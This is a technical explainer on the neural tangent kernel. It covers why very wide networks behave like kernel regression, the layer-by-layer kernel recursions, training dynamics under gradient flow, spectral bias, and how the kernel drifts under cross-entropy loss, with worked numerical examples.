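# The neural tangent kernel: which functions a wide network learns and how it behaves away from its training data

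## What is the neural tangent kernel, and why does it stay fixed in a very wide network?

The neural tangent kernel (NTK) is a function of two inputs that measures how far a training step on one of them moves a neural network's output on the other. Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler introduced it in *Neural Tangent Kernel* (2018) and proved that, as a network's hidden layers grow ever wider, the kernel stops depending on the random starting weights and hardly changes during training. A very wide network therefore behaves like kernel regression, which predicts with a weighted sum of similarities between a new input and the training inputs. Kernel regression has an exact solution, so the NTK gives a formula for the function a wide network learns, even on inputs far from its training data. Real networks have finite width, so experiments are needed to show how well the formula describes them.

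### Networks, training and kernels

A neural network is a function f(x; θ) that maps an input x, a list of numbers, to an output, which for simplicity is a single number here. The symbol θ stands for all the adjustable parameters. The input passes through layers of neurons. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the values in the previous layer, usually adds a constant (its bias), and applies a nonlinear function σ, the activation function. Papers on the neural tangent kernel mostly use the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, σ(z) = max(0, z). The layers between the input and the output are called hidden layers, and the number of neurons in a layer is its width.

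Training starts from random parameters and lowers a loss, which scores the errors on n training examples (xᵢ, yᵢ). The theory is simplest for the squared loss

L(θ) = ½ Σᵢ (f(xᵢ; θ) − yᵢ)².

Gradient descent repeatedly computes the gradient of the loss (its partial derivatives with respect to every parameter) and subtracts η times that gradient from the parameters θ, where η is a small number called the learning rate. If the steps shrink towards zero while their number grows, the jagged path of θ becomes a smooth one called gradient flow, which follows dθ/dt = −∇L(θ). Sutherland (2024) explains in the lecture notes *Neural Tangent Kernels* that gradient flow is often much easier to analyse. One then checks that finite steps stay close enough to it.

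A kernel K(x, x′) is a symmetric measure of similarity between two inputs. Every kernel has a list of features φ(x), possibly infinite, such that K(x, x′) is the inner product φ(x)·φ(x′), the sum of the products of matching entries. Kernel regression predicts f(x) = Σᵢ cᵢ K(x, xᵢ), where the xᵢ are the training inputs, and picks the coefficients cᵢ to fit the labels. The kernel and the data entirely determine how the method generalises.

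### What a single training step does

Suppose that gradient descent takes one step on one example (x′, y′). The parameters change by

Δθ = −η (f(x′; θ) − y′) ∇f(x′; θ),

where ∇f is the gradient of the output, not of the loss, with respect to the parameters. At any other input x, the output changes to first order by ∇f(x; θ)·Δθ, which is

Δf(x) ≈ −η (f(x′; θ) − y′) Θ(x, x′), with Θ(x, x′) = ∇f(x; θ)·∇f(x′; θ).

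The quantity Θ(x, x′) is the neural tangent kernel. A training step on x′ changes the output at x by the learning rate times the error at x′ times the kernel value. If the output at x′ is 0.5 too low and the learning rate is 0.1, a kernel value of 0.7 raises the output at x by 0.035, and a kernel value of zero leaves it unchanged.

With all n examples at once, the training outputs u = (f(x₁), …, f(xₙ)) obey

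du/dt = −H (u − y)

under gradient flow, where H is the n × n matrix of kernel values between training inputs. Arora, Du and colleagues (2019), in *On Exact Computation with an Infinitely Wide Neural Net*, obtain this equation by plain differentiation. It holds for any differentiable network at any width, and so far nothing in it is an approximation. It is hard to use, though, because H depends on θ and θ moves. The kernel computed from a network's actual weights, the empirical NTK, is random at the start, since the weights are random, and then drifts.

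One kind of model escapes the problem. If f(x; θ) = θ·φ(x) for some unchanging features φ, the gradient with respect to θ is φ(x) whatever θ is, and the kernel never moves. So the claim that a wide network has a nearly constant kernel amounts to the claim that it is nearly linear in its parameters. (It stays nonlinear in its inputs.)

### Why width removes the randomness

The mechanism is easiest to see in a two-layer network, which has one hidden layer of N neurons and an output layer. Sutherland uses the version

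f(x; θ) = (1/√N) Σⱼ aⱼ σ(wⱼ·x),

in which wⱼ holds the input weights of neuron j, each output weight aⱼ is +1 or −1 and stays put, and training adjusts only the wⱼ. Initialisation draws every entry of wⱼ from a standard normal distribution.

Putting the factor 1/√N in front is called the NTK parametrisation. Common practice leaves it out and draws smaller random weights instead, with variance one over the width. Both conventions can represent the same functions, but their gradients differ in size, which determines whether the kernel has a sensible limit. *Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models* (Lee, Xiao and colleagues, 2019) points out that the two conventions train identically once the learning rate of each group of weights is rescaled by a factor that depends on width. Jacot and colleagues note that, with their settings, a learning rate of 1.0 behaves much like a learning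 rate of 0.01 in a conventional network of width 100.

The gradient of f with respect to wⱼ is aⱼ σ′(wⱼ·x) x/√N. Taking the inner product of two such gradients and adding over the neurons gives

Θ(x, x′) = (x·x′) · (1/N) Σⱼ σ′(wⱼ·x) σ′(wⱼ·x′),

since aⱼ² = 1. The two factors 1/√N have combined into 1/N, so the sum is now an average over N independent random neurons. By the law of large numbers that average approaches its expected value as N grows, with a leftover fluctuation of order 1/√N. Two networks with different random weights then have almost the same kernel, although their weights have nothing in common. The limit is the infinite-width NTK.

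### Why training leaves the kernel where it was

The gradient with respect to each wⱼ has a factor of 1/√N, so each neuron's weights move a distance of order 1/√N, as long as the errors summed over training time stay bounded. The output is a sum of N terms with a factor of 1/√N in front, so these movements change it by about N × (1/√N) × (1/√N), which is of order one and enough to fit the labels. The kernel is an average of N terms, with a factor of 1/N in front, so the same movements change it by only about N × (1/N) × (1/√N) = 1/√N, which approaches zero as the network gets wider.

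That argument needs σ′ to change smoothly. ReLU's slope jumps from 0 to 1, so the argument for ReLU instead counts the neurons whose slope flips. When a neuron's weighted sum moves by order 1/√N, its slope can flip only if the sum was already within about 1/√N of zero, and only a fraction of order 1/√N of all neurons are that close. The proven bound for ReLU is weaker than this rough count suggests. For smooth activations, Sutherland's bound on the gap between the network and its linear approximation shrinks as 1/√N, for parameters within a given distance of the start. The ReLU bound in the same notes shrinks as N^(−1/6), so making it ten times smaller takes a network a million times wider.

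*On the linearity of large non-linear models* (2020) restates this in terms of curvature. The Hessian is the matrix of second derivatives of f with respect to the parameters, and measures how fast the gradient changes as the parameters move. If the Hessian is small compared with the gradient throughout a ball around the starting point, f is close to linear in that ball and the kernel is close to constant. In the two-layer example, every second derivative involves a single neuron and has a factor of 1/√N, while the gradient's many small entries together give it a length of order one.

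In experiments, the kernel changes less during training as the network gets wider, as predicted. Lee and colleagues trained ReLU networks with three hidden layers on 128 images of handwritten digits for 131,072 steps, at many widths n. The relative change in the input and output weights fell as 1/√n, and the change in the weights between hidden layers fell as 1/n. The kernel's relative change fell at a rate closer to 1/n than to 1/√n. Jacot and colleagues plotted the kernel of a four-layer network at widths 500 and 10,000, using ten random starts for each. The average kernel was nearly the same at both widths, but individual kernels varied more at width 500. After 200 steps, the kernels of the narrower networks had visibly grown, while those of the wider networks had barely changed.

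### The infinite-width theorem

Jacot and colleagues prove the result in a two-part theorem for fully connected networks of any fixed depth, in which every neuron takes input from the whole layer before it. They assume that the network uses the NTK parametrisation, that all weights and biases start as independent standard normal numbers, and that the training set is finite.

- At initialisation: if σ is Lipschitz, meaning that its slope is bounded, then as the hidden widths go to infinity the NTK converges in probability to a non-random kernel. That kernel depends only on the depth, on σ and on the variances of the initial parameters.
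- During training: if σ also has a bounded second derivative, the NTK stays at that same limit uniformly over the training interval from 0 to T, provided that the accumulated training signal up to time T remains bounded as the width grows. For squared loss the signal is the error itself, which only shrinks, so any finite T will do.

The proof has three limitations. It takes the widths of the hidden layers to infinity one at a time, starting with the first, whereas real networks have layers of comparable width. It covers training for a finite time, not training to convergence. ReLU, the activation function that most people use, has no second derivative at zero, so the second part of the proof does not strictly apply to it, although Jacot and colleagues remark that their smoothness assumptions do not seem to be necessary.

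Arora and colleagues, who call the original proof "slightly heuristic", close these gaps for ReLU networks. They give all hidden layers the same finite width, multiply the network's output by a small constant so that it starts near zero, and train for unlimited time. They show that the network's prediction on a given test input of length one then lies, with high probability, within any chosen tolerance of the kernel regression prediction. This guarantee requires a width polynomial in the number of examples, among other quantities. Even their bound for the kernel at initialisation requires a width of order L⁶/ε⁴ with L hidden layers, up to a logarithmic factor, to bring the error below (L + 1)ε. For three hidden layers and ε = 0.1, L⁶/ε⁴ is about 7.3 million. These bounds prove that the limit is real, but the kernels that Jacot and colleagues measured at widths of 500 and 10,000 suggest that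 they greatly overestimate how wide a network has to be.

### Two kernels, computed layer by layer

For fully connected networks, a short recursion involving a second kernel gives the limit in the theorem.

Before training, a wide network is a random function. Each output is a sum of many small random contributions, so by the central limit theorem the outputs at any set of inputs follow a joint normal distribution with mean zero. The covariance of the outputs at x and x′ over random initialisations is the neural network Gaussian process (NNGP) kernel, κ(x, x′). Another common name for it is the conjugate kernel (Bietti and Bach, 2020, *Deep Equals Shallow for ReLU Networks in Kernel Regimes*).

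Write κₕ and Θₕ for the two kernels of a network with h hidden layers and no biases. Both start from the ordinary inner product, κ₀(x, x′) = Θ₀(x, x′) = x·x′. Each further layer then applies

κₕ(x, x′) = c E[σ(a) σ(b)],

κ̇ₕ(x, x′) = c E[σ′(a) σ′(b)],

Θₕ(x, x′) = Θₕ₋₁(x, x′) κ̇ₕ(x, x′) + κₕ(x, x′).

Here a and b are the inputs that one neuron in layer h receives when the network processes x and x′. They are jointly normal with mean zero, and κₕ₋₁ supplies their variances and covariance. The constant c keeps the signal from growing or fading with depth, and equals 2 for ReLU. (The version of Jacot and colleagues has no such constant. It divides the first inner product by the input dimension and adds a term for the biases at each layer.)

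In the last line of the recursion, the term κₕ comes from training the output layer, and the term Θₕ₋₁κ̇ₕ comes from training the layers below it. If only the output layer is trained and the rest keep their random values, Θₕ₋₁κ̇ₕ disappears and the network performs kernel regression with κ in place of Θ. When all layers are trained, κ describes the network before training and Θ describes how training changes it. Both kernels affect the trained network's output, because training starts from a random function and does not remove it at every input.

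### The two-layer ReLU network

For ReLU the expectations have closed forms. Take two inputs of length one at an angle whose cosine is u. The slope σ′ is 1 when a neuron's weighted sum is positive and 0 otherwise, so E[σ′(a) σ′(b)] is the probability that a random direction lies within 90 degrees of both inputs. That probability is (π − arccos u)/(2π), and the constant c doubles it. A similar calculation gives κ:

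κ̇(u) = (π − arccos u)/π,

κ(u) = [u(π − arccos u) + √(1 − u²)]/π.

One step of the recursion, Θ(u) = u κ̇(u) + κ(u), then yields

Θ(u) = 2u(π − arccos u)/π + √(1 − u²)/π.

*On the Inductive Bias of Neural Tangent Kernels* (Bietti and Mairal, 2019) gives this formula for a two-layer ReLU network without biases, in which both layers train and the output carries a factor √(2/N). For inputs of other lengths, the kernel is this formula times the product of the two lengths.

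The table lists the values of the formulas at four cosines, the only ones possible between two strings of three entries, each +1 or −1, scaled to length one. The last column gives the values for a network with two hidden layers, obtained by applying the recursion once more.

| Cosine u | κ̇(u) | κ(u), NNGP kernel | Θ(u), NTK | NTK with two hidden layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
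| 1/3 | 0.608 | 0.503 | 0.706 | 1.082 |
| −1/3 | 0.392 | 0.169 | 0.039 | 0.429 |
| −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.318 |

A training step on x changes the output at x most. It changes the output about a third as much at an input whose cosine with x is 1/3, and barely at all when the cosine is −1/3. The effect at −x is zero, because without biases no ReLU neuron is active on both x and −x. Adding a second hidden layer makes the effect at −x nonzero. The first layer's activations are never negative, so the activation vectors for x and −x are at right angles rather than opposite, and some second-layer neurons respond to both.

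### Eigenfunctions and eigenvalues

The kernel matrix H mixes the errors on different examples, since a correction at one input spills over to the others. Certain patterns of error do not mix. Take two training inputs with cosine 1/3, for which the two-layer kernel gives

| | x₁ | x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 2 | 0.706 |
| x₂ | 0.706 | 2 |

Multiplying this matrix by (1, 1) gives 2.706 times (1, 1), and multiplying it by (1, −1) gives 1.294 times (1, −1). The matrix only rescales these two vectors, so they are its eigenvectors, and the scaling factors are its eigenvalues. By the training equation du/dt = −H(u − y), an error that is the same at both inputs decays at rate 2.706, and an error of equal size but opposite sign at the two inputs decays at rate 1.294. Any other error is a combination of these two. For example, an error of 1 at x₁ and 0 at x₂ is half of (1, 1) plus half of (1, −1), and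 the (1, 1) part decays about twice as fast.

The same idea works for a distribution of inputs. An average replaces the matrix product, so the kernel turns a function g into the function E[Θ(x, x′) g(x′)], where the average is over x′. An eigenfunction is a function that this operation only rescales, and its eigenvalue is the scaling factor. (Averaging over the two inputs above instead of summing would halve both eigenvalues, to 1.353 and 0.647, and leave the patterns unchanged.) Eigenfunctions depend on the input distribution as well as on the kernel. For inputs spread evenly over a sphere, Bietti and Mairal use the spherical harmonics as eigenfunctions. These are the sphere's counterpart to sine waves on a circle, and each eigenvalue depends only on the harmonic's degree, a kind of frequency.

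The kernel's eigenvalues on real data can be very unequal. Jacot and colleagues computed the three largest for 512 images from MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, using a network of width 10,000 to approximate an infinitely wide one. The eigenvalues were 0.0457, 0.00108 and 0.00078. The first eigenfunction was almost constant, so a wide network corrects its average output on these images about forty times faster than it corrects its error along the second eigenfunction.

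### The kernel regime and feature learning

Training in which the NTK stays almost constant is called the kernel regime, or lazy training. In this regime, the data determine the weights in a sum of kernel values but do not affect the kernel itself, which the architecture and initialisation fix before training. The alternative is feature learning, in which the hidden layers and the empirical NTK change in response to the data. A network that learns features can come to treat two inputs as similar because the labels show that they belong together, which a fixed kernel cannot do.

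Great width alone does not put a network in the kernel regime. Sutherland stresses that the result depends on the right scaling of the parameters and fails under other scalings. *On the linearity of large non-linear models* seems to disagree, since it holds that the transition to linearity is not due to a choice of scaling. But it also says that the transition does not occur in all infinitely wide networks, and its positive results concern networks with a linear output layer. The findings of Lee and colleagues help reconcile the two positions, because the kernel regime also appears under the conventional parametrisation if the learning rate shrinks suitably with width. The kernel regime depends on how far training moves the parameters compared with the distance over which the gradient changes direction.

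Researchers also dispute whether "no feature learning" is a fair description of the limit. St-Arnaud, Carvalho and Farnadi (2025), in *Revisiting the Neural Tangent Kernel*, trained ReLU networks with two hidden layers on a text dataset and measured how far the last hidden layer moved. The whole layer moved 4.9 at width 10,000 and 10.6 at width 30,000, while the largest movement of any single neuron was only about 0.10 and 0.14. They conclude that the sharp division between lazy training and feature learning may be too simple. The collective movement, which Jacot and colleagues had already noted, is real but compatible with a constant kernel. N movements of size 1/√N add up to a distance of order one, whereas the layer's activations have a total length of order √N, so the average over neurons that enters the kernel still converges. The single-neuron figures are also hard to reconcile with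 any claim about the limit, because they rose with width when under the theorem they should fall, and two widths are too few to show why.

Practical networks are finite, are often trained with learning rates too large for the linear approximation, and may leave the kernel regime early in training. Sutherland suggests computing the empirical NTK at the start of training and again after a hundred steps to see whether it has changed. Even if it has, the one-step formula remains valid with the current kernel, so the empirical NTK still describes what the next small step will do.

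## How does the learned function change during training, and where does it end?

When the kernel stays fixed, gradient flow on the squared loss becomes a linear differential equation. Its exact solution gives the network's output at every input and every moment of training.

### The training equation and its solution

Let X be the list of n training inputs, Y the list of their labels, and f_t(X) the network's outputs on X after training for time t. For any input x, let Θ(x, X) be the row of n kernel values between x and the training inputs. Then Θ(X, X) is the n × n kernel matrix H.

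Gradient flow changes the parameters at the rate dθ/dt = −Σᵢ (f_t(xᵢ) − yᵢ) ∇f_t(xᵢ). By the chain rule, the output at x changes at the rate ∇f_t(x)·dθ/dt, and every inner product of gradients in that expression is a kernel value. So

df_t(x)/dt = −Θ(x, X)(f_t(X) − Y).

The only errors on the right-hand side are those on the training inputs. At those inputs, this is the earlier equation du/dt = −H(u − y), with u = f_t(X) and y = Y.

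With a constant H, the solution on the training inputs is

f_t(X) = Y + e^(−tH)(f_0(X) − Y),

where the matrix e^(−tH) has the same eigenvectors as H, with e^(−λt) in place of each eigenvalue λ. If all the eigenvalues of H are positive, this matrix shrinks to zero and the outputs reach the labels.

A new input needs no separate differential equation. The training equation gives f_t(X) − Y = −H⁻¹ df_t(X)/dt, and substituting this into the equation for x gives df_t(x)/dt = Θ(x, X)H⁻¹ df_t(X)/dt. The factor Θ(x, X)H⁻¹ does not depend on time, so integrating from 0 to t gives

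f_t(x) = f_0(x) + Θ(x, X)Θ(X, X)⁻¹(f_t(X) − f_0(X)).

The change at x is a fixed weighted sum of the changes at the training inputs. As t grows, f_t(X) approaches Y, and the learned function ends at

f_∞(x) = f_0(x) + Θ(x, X)Θ(X, X)⁻¹(Y − f_0(X)).

This formula is easy to misprint. We can check the sign by setting x equal to a training input xᵢ. The row Θ(xᵢ, X) is then the i-th row of H, so multiplying by H⁻¹ picks out the i-th entry of the bracket, and the result is f_0(xᵢ) + yᵢ − f_0(xᵢ) = yᵢ, the correct training label. The opposite sign fails this check, but writing f_0(x) instead of f_0(X) inside the bracket still gives yᵢ, even though that version is generally wrong at inputs outside the training set.

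Regrouping the terms gives kernel regression on the labels, Θ(x, X)H⁻¹Y, plus the seed part, f_0(x) − Θ(x, X)H⁻¹f_0(X). The seed part is zero at the training inputs and matters most far from them.

The inverse H⁻¹ exists only if no eigenvalue of H is zero. If an eigenvalue is zero, the error along its eigenvector never changes. Jacot and colleagues proved that no eigenvalue is zero for distinct inputs on the unit sphere and any activation function that is Lipschitz and not a polynomial, in networks with biases and at least one hidden layer. *Divergence of Empirical Neural Tangent Kernel in Classification Problems* (Yu, Tian and Chen, 2025) proves the same for ReLU networks with biases on any closed and bounded set of inputs, and for residual networks, in which each layer adds its result to the values it received.

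### How fast each part of the error decays

Let v be an eigenvector of H with length one and eigenvalue λ. The part of the error along v is the number a_t = v·(f_t(X) − Y). Multiplying the training equation by v gives da_t/dt = −λa_t, so

a_t = a_0 e^(−λt).

A hundredfold reduction takes 4.6/λ time units. For the two largest eigenvalues that Jacot and colleagues measured on handwritten digits, the reduction takes about 100 and 4,300 units, respectively.

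For a worked example, take two training inputs that the kernel treats as nearly the same, with kernel matrix [[1, 0.9], [0.9, 1]] and targets (1, 0), and suppose that the network's output starts at zero everywhere. The eigenvectors are again (1, 1) and (1, −1), now with eigenvalues 1.9 and 0.1. The targets are half of (1, 1) plus half of (1, −1), so

f_t(x₁) = ½(1 − e^(−1.9t)) + ½(1 − e^(−0.1t)),

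f_t(x₂) = ½(1 − e^(−1.9t)) − ½(1 − e^(−0.1t)).

The table also follows a third input, outside the training set, whose kernel values with x₁ and x₂ are 0.5 and 0.3.

| Time t | Output at x₁ (target 1) | Output at x₂ (target 0) | Output at the new input |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.473 | 0.378 | 0.274 |
| 5 | 0.697 | 0.303 | 0.604 |
| 10 | 0.816 | 0.184 | 0.843 |
| 30 | 0.975 | 0.025 | 1.161 |
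| end | 1 | 0 | 1.211 |

By t = 1 the network has learned 85% of the two targets' average, 0.5, but less than 10% of the difference between them. The output at x₂ starts at its correct value, then climbs to about 0.40 at t = 1.6 because corrections at x₁ also raise the output at x₂. It then falls back slowly, and the total loss decreases throughout training.

The prediction at the new input ends above both labels. The final coefficients H⁻¹Y are 5.26 for x₁ and −4.74 for x₂. They are large and opposite in sign because the kernel barely separates the two inputs and the labels are far apart. The prediction is 0.5 × 5.26 − 0.3 × 4.74 = 1.21, of which 1.00 comes from the difference between the labels, which training fits slowly. Predictions away from the training data can therefore depend mostly on the part of the labels that training fits last.

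### Early stopping and the learning rate

After time t, training has removed a fraction 1 − e^(−λt) of the error along each eigenvector with eigenvalue λ. The fit is almost complete along eigenvectors with λ well above 1/t and has hardly begun along those with λ well below it, so the stopping time acts as a cut-off on the eigenvalues. Jacot and colleagues offer this as a theoretical motive for early stopping, the practice of ending training before the network fully fits the labels. Independent random errors in the labels are spread evenly over all the eigenvectors. If the true function lies mostly along the few with large eigenvalues, stopping early keeps most of the function and leaves out most of the noise.

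Suppose that in the two-point example the true value at both inputs is 0.5, and the labels 1 and 0 differ only because of noise. Stopping at t = 1 leaves errors of 0.03 and 0.12, whereas training to the end raises both errors to 0.5. But if the difference between the labels is real, stopping at t = 1 misses nearly all of it. Whether early stopping helps therefore depends on the target function, which the kernel contains no information about.

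Real training takes finite steps, and each step of gradient descent with learning rate η multiplies the error along an eigenvector by 1 − ηλ. The error shrinks only if this factor lies between −1 and 1, so η must be below 2/λ_max, where λ_max is the largest eigenvalue. (If the loss is an average over the n examples instead of a sum, the limit is n times as high.) In the example the limit is 2/1.9, or about 1.05. At η = 1.1 the shared error changes sign and grows by 9% at every step. At η = 1 the slow error shrinks by 10% per step and takes 44 steps to fall a hundredfold. A kernel with very unequal eigenvalues is therefore slow to train to completion at any constant learning rate, because the largest eigenvalue limits the step size and error along the eigenvector with the smallest eigenvalue then shrinks only slightly per step.

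### Do finite networks follow the solution?

Lee and colleagues tested this by comparing networks with their linearised versions. The linearised version of a network keeps only the first-order dependence on the parameters:

f_lin(x; θ) = f(x; θ₀) + ∇f(x; θ₀)·(θ − θ₀),

where θ₀ holds the starting parameters. Its kernel is the empirical NTK at the start and never changes, so it obeys the solution above exactly. For squared loss, they prove that the gap between a network and its linearised version shrinks as one over the square root of the width, provided that the learning rate is below a threshold set by the kernel's smallest and largest eigenvalues.

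Their experiments covered fully connected, convolutional and residual networks, trained on all the data at once or on small batches, with learning rates low enough for gradient flow to be a good approximation. The tasks were to distinguish horses from planes in CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs, and to classify all ten classes of CIFAR-10 and of MNIST. The most demanding case was a wide residual network, modified to have 1,024 channels in every layer (channels are the convolutional counterpart of neurons). They trained it on all of CIFAR-10 with squared loss and momentum, a variant of gradient descent in which each step carries over part of the previous one. The linearised model's training curves closely matched the real network's here too. They also trained many networks from different random starts and tested them on inputs interpolated between two training images. The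 mean and variance of the outputs across networks followed the predicted values throughout training.

The gap shrank with width and grew with dataset size, so a network that is wide enough for a few hundred images may be too narrow for fifty thousand. The network's own starting kernel also gave more accurate predictions than the infinite-width NTK. This makes sense because the random starting weights move the kernel further from its limit than training does.

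These results are good evidence that the solution describes real training when layers are wide and learning rates are low. They provide little evidence about networks trained with the large learning rates common in practice, and Lee and colleagues acknowledge that some layers of modern networks may operate far from the linearised regime.

### Spectral bias

The eigenvectors of H depend on the training sample and describe errors only on its inputs. As the sample grows, they approach the eigenfunctions of the kernel for the input distribution. In the limit of infinite width and infinite data, the error along an eigenfunction with eigenvalue λ decays as e^(−λt), where the loss is now averaged over examples. A wide network therefore learns the eigenfunctions with the largest eigenvalues first. For the input distributions that researchers have worked out, these are mostly functions that vary slowly.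 This tendency to learn simple components first is called spectral bias, and researchers observed it in experiments before they could explain it with the NTK.

The order matters a great deal in practice because the eigenvalues are very unequal. In *Spectral Bias Outside the Training Set for Deep Networks*, Bowman and Montúfar (2022) computed them on batches of 2,000 images for a small convolutional network on MNIST and a two-layer network with 4,000 hidden neurons on CIFAR-10. In both cases they found a few very large eigenvalues and a long tail of small ones.

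Cao, Fang and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Understanding the Spectral Bias of Deep Learning*, prove a version for finite width and finite data. They consider two-layer ReLU networks without biases, train both layers by gradient descent on the squared loss, and place the inputs on the unit sphere. Take the top r eigenfunctions, with λ_r the smallest eigenvalue among them. After T steps, the part of the training error along these eigenfunctions is at most 2(1 − λ_r)^T times the corresponding part of the labels, plus a tolerance ε. The result needs the following conditions:

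- The number of examples must be at least of order 1/ε² times the larger of M⁴r² and 1/(λ_r − λ_(r+1))², up to logarithmic factors, where M is a bound on the size of the eigenfunctions.
- The width must be at least a polynomial in T, 1/λ_r and 1/ε.
- The network's output must carry a small factor, of order ε, so that it starts near zero, and the learning rate must be small enough.

The labels can take any values of size at most one. A network too narrow to fit the whole target function still learns the function's top components, and it needs more width and more examples to learn each additional component.

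Cao and colleagues calculate how the eigenvalue of a spherical harmonic depends on its degree when inputs are spread evenly over the sphere. Degrees 0 and 1 have the largest eigenvalues. The eigenvalues of the higher even degrees fall quickly as the degree increases, and those of odd degrees from 3 upwards are all zero. The zeros arise because the network has no biases. Since max(0, z) = z/2 + |z|/2, the part of a bias-free two-layer ReLU network that changes sign when x does is exactly linear in x. Such a network therefore cannot represent a harmonic of degree 3, whatever its width or training time.

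For even degrees k much smaller than the dimension d, they give a lower bound of order d^(1−k) on the eigenvalue. This appears to be too large by at least one power of d. The eigenvalues, counted once per eigenfunction, add up to the kernel's value Θ(x, x), which is a constant. There are about d^k/k! harmonics of degree k, so the eigenvalue can be at most of order d^(−k). The correction strengthens the conclusion that high-degree functions are very slow to learn in high dimension.

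In their main experiment, Cao and colleagues trained a network with 4,096 hidden neurons to fit a sum of harmonics of degrees 1, 2 and 4 on 1,000 random points of the sphere in ten dimensions. The error in degree 1 vanished first, then degree 2, then degree 4, and each fell roughly exponentially, as predicted. The order stayed the same when they gave the higher degrees larger coefficients. The network also learned the lower degrees faster on three uneven input distributions, for which the harmonics are no longer the exact eigenfunctions. The first had three quarters of its points on one half of the sphere, the second consisted of points from a stretched normal distribution scaled to length one, and the third was a mixture of three such distributions.

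The theorem of Cao and colleagues covers errors on the training inputs, but a network could in principle learn a smooth function at those inputs and behave quite differently between them. Bowman and Montúfar rule this out for the early part of training. They compare the network's error function over the whole input space with the ideal error function for infinite width and infinite data. At every time t up to a stopping time T, the squared difference between the two functions, averaged over the input distribution, is at most t²ε. The bound is tighter along the top eigenfunctions. The result requires a width of order T⁴/ε² and a number of examples of order T²/ε², up to logarithmic factors.

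Their theorem covers deep networks with fully connected, convolutional and residual layers, trained by gradient flow on squared loss. The depth must stay fixed as the layers widen, the target function must be bounded, and the activation must have a continuous second derivative, which excludes ReLU. They define the network as the difference between two copies that start with identical weights but don't share them during training, so its initial output is exactly zero. They also assume that the initial kernel converges to its infinite-width limit at a rate that earlier work makes plausible.

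The theorem is notable for needing few examples compared with the number of parameters. An earlier theorem by the same two authors required many more examples than parameters, a condition that practical networks rarely meet. The new proof does not depend on the number of parameters, because near the starting point only a few directions in parameter space have much effect on the output. Width and sample size can therefore grow in proportion to each other, whereas most NTK proofs require the width to grow as a polynomial in the sample size.

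The required widths and sample sizes are still far from practical. To guarantee an average squared difference of 0.01 at t = 10, ε has to be 0.0001, which makes T⁴/ε² equal to 10¹², before any constants. To learn all eigenfunctions down to an eigenvalue λ, the required width grows as λ^(−8) and the number of examples as λ^(−6), so halving λ requires 256 times the width and 64 times as many examples. Bowman and Montúfar also cite evidence that the kernel adapts to the target later in training, a period their stopping time excludes. The bound covers "the whole input space" only as an average over the training distribution, so it doesn't constrain the network's behaviour on inputs outside that distribution.

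### Cross-entropy loss

Most classifiers train with cross-entropy loss instead of squared loss. With two classes, labelled 0 and 1, the network's output f(x) becomes a probability p(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−f(x))) that the label is 1, and the loss is minus the logarithm of the probability assigned to the correct label. The training equation turns into

df_t(x)/dt = −Σᵢ Θ(x, xᵢ)(p_t(xᵢ) − yᵢ).

The only change is that the error term uses a probability in place of the output, but training then has no end point. A probability reaches 0 or 1 only when the output is infinite, so the error never reaches zero and the outputs keep growing.

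The outputs grow slowly. For a single training example with label 1, a constant kernel value λ = Θ(x₁, x₁) and an output that starts at zero, the equation has the solution f + e^f = λt + 1, so f is close to ln(λt) for large t. The output is about 4.6 at λt = 100 and about 9.2 at λt = 10,000. With many examples, the parameters can still change a lot, because moving the outputs by an amount a along an eigenvector of the kernel matrix requires a parameter change of length a/√λ, which is large when the eigenvalue λ is small.

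Yu and colleagues prove that, under these conditions, the empirical NTK of a fully connected or residual ReLU network differs from the infinite-width NTK by at least λ₀/(2n²) for some pair of inputs at some time in training, whatever the width. Here λ₀ is the smallest eigenvalue of the infinite-width kernel matrix on the n training inputs. They argue by contradiction. If the kernel stayed close to its limit, the eigenvalues of its matrix on the training inputs would stay positive, and the outputs there would have to grow without bound. Unbounded outputs require unbounded weights, which make the gradients and therefore the kernel unbounded too.

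However, the guaranteed drift is small. For a kernel matrix like the one in the two-point example, λ₀/(2n²) is 0.1/8 = 0.0125, against kernel values of about 1, and the bound shrinks further as n grows. The theorem therefore rules out a kernel that stays within an ever smaller distance of its limit for all time, but the evidence for a large drift comes from experiments. Yu and colleagues trained a network of width 2,000 on six points of a circle with alternating labels. The outputs at all six points kept growing over 10,000 passes through the data, while the kernel moved away from its initial shape. They also trained a four-layer network of width 500 to separate odd from even MNIST digits, and the kernel values they tracked kept growing over 100,000 passes. They say they have not proved that the kernel tends to infinity, or how fast it moves.

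This is consistent with the theorem of Jacot and colleagues because the two results take their limits in a different order. The error p − y is never larger than 1, so the signal accumulated over any fixed training time is bounded, and a wide enough network stays in the kernel regime for that long. If the width is fixed and training continues indefinitely, the network eventually leaves the regime. In Lee and colleagues' experiments with cross-entropy on MNIST, the network and its linearised version could agree well, but if the two had already separated before their outputs began to grow steadily, the gap grew much larger late in training.

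Plenk, Calvo-Ordoñez and colleagues show two ways to keep the kernel fixed under cross-entropy in *The Neural Tangent Kernel for Classification* (2026). The first adds a penalty ½β‖θ − θ₀‖² to the loss, which pulls the parameters back towards their starting values. The second is label smoothing, which replaces the targets 1 and 0 with less extreme probabilities. With targets of 0.95 and 0.05, the best output is ln(0.95/0.05) ≈ 2.9 instead of infinity. In either case, they prove that the gap between a network of width N and its linearised version stays below a constant times (log N)^c/√N, where c depends only on the architecture. The bound holds at all times and for all inputs in a bounded region. The proof requires a smooth activation function. It also treats the conversion to probabilities as part of the loss, because the kernel of the probabilities themselves changes during training.

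With the penalty, the learned function again has an end point. Training stops when β(θ − θ₀) = Σᵢ (yᵢ − p(xᵢ)) ∇f(xᵢ), and for the linearised network, taking the inner product with ∇f(x) gives

f_∞(x) = f_0(x) + (1/β) Σᵢ Θ(x, xᵢ)(yᵢ − p_∞(xᵢ)).

This is still the initial function plus a weighted sum of kernel values. The final probabilities p_∞ appear on both sides, so one first has to solve the equation numerically on the n training inputs. The earlier relation between the change at a new input and the changes at the training inputs still holds, and only the final training outputs differ. Its derivation didn't depend on the form of the loss, only on the fact that errors affect the output at x through Θ(x, X).

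Plenk and colleagues repeated the odd-even experiment on MNIST. With ordinary labels the kernel diverged, as Yu and colleagues had found. With a penalty of β = 0.01 it stayed almost constant, even in a fairly narrow network. With label smoothing it moved noticeably from its starting value before settling. They attribute this movement to the greater width that the theorem needs for label smoothing. Ordinary weight decay, the usual penalty in practice, pulls the weights towards zero rather than their starting values, so the theorem for the penalty does not directly cover it.

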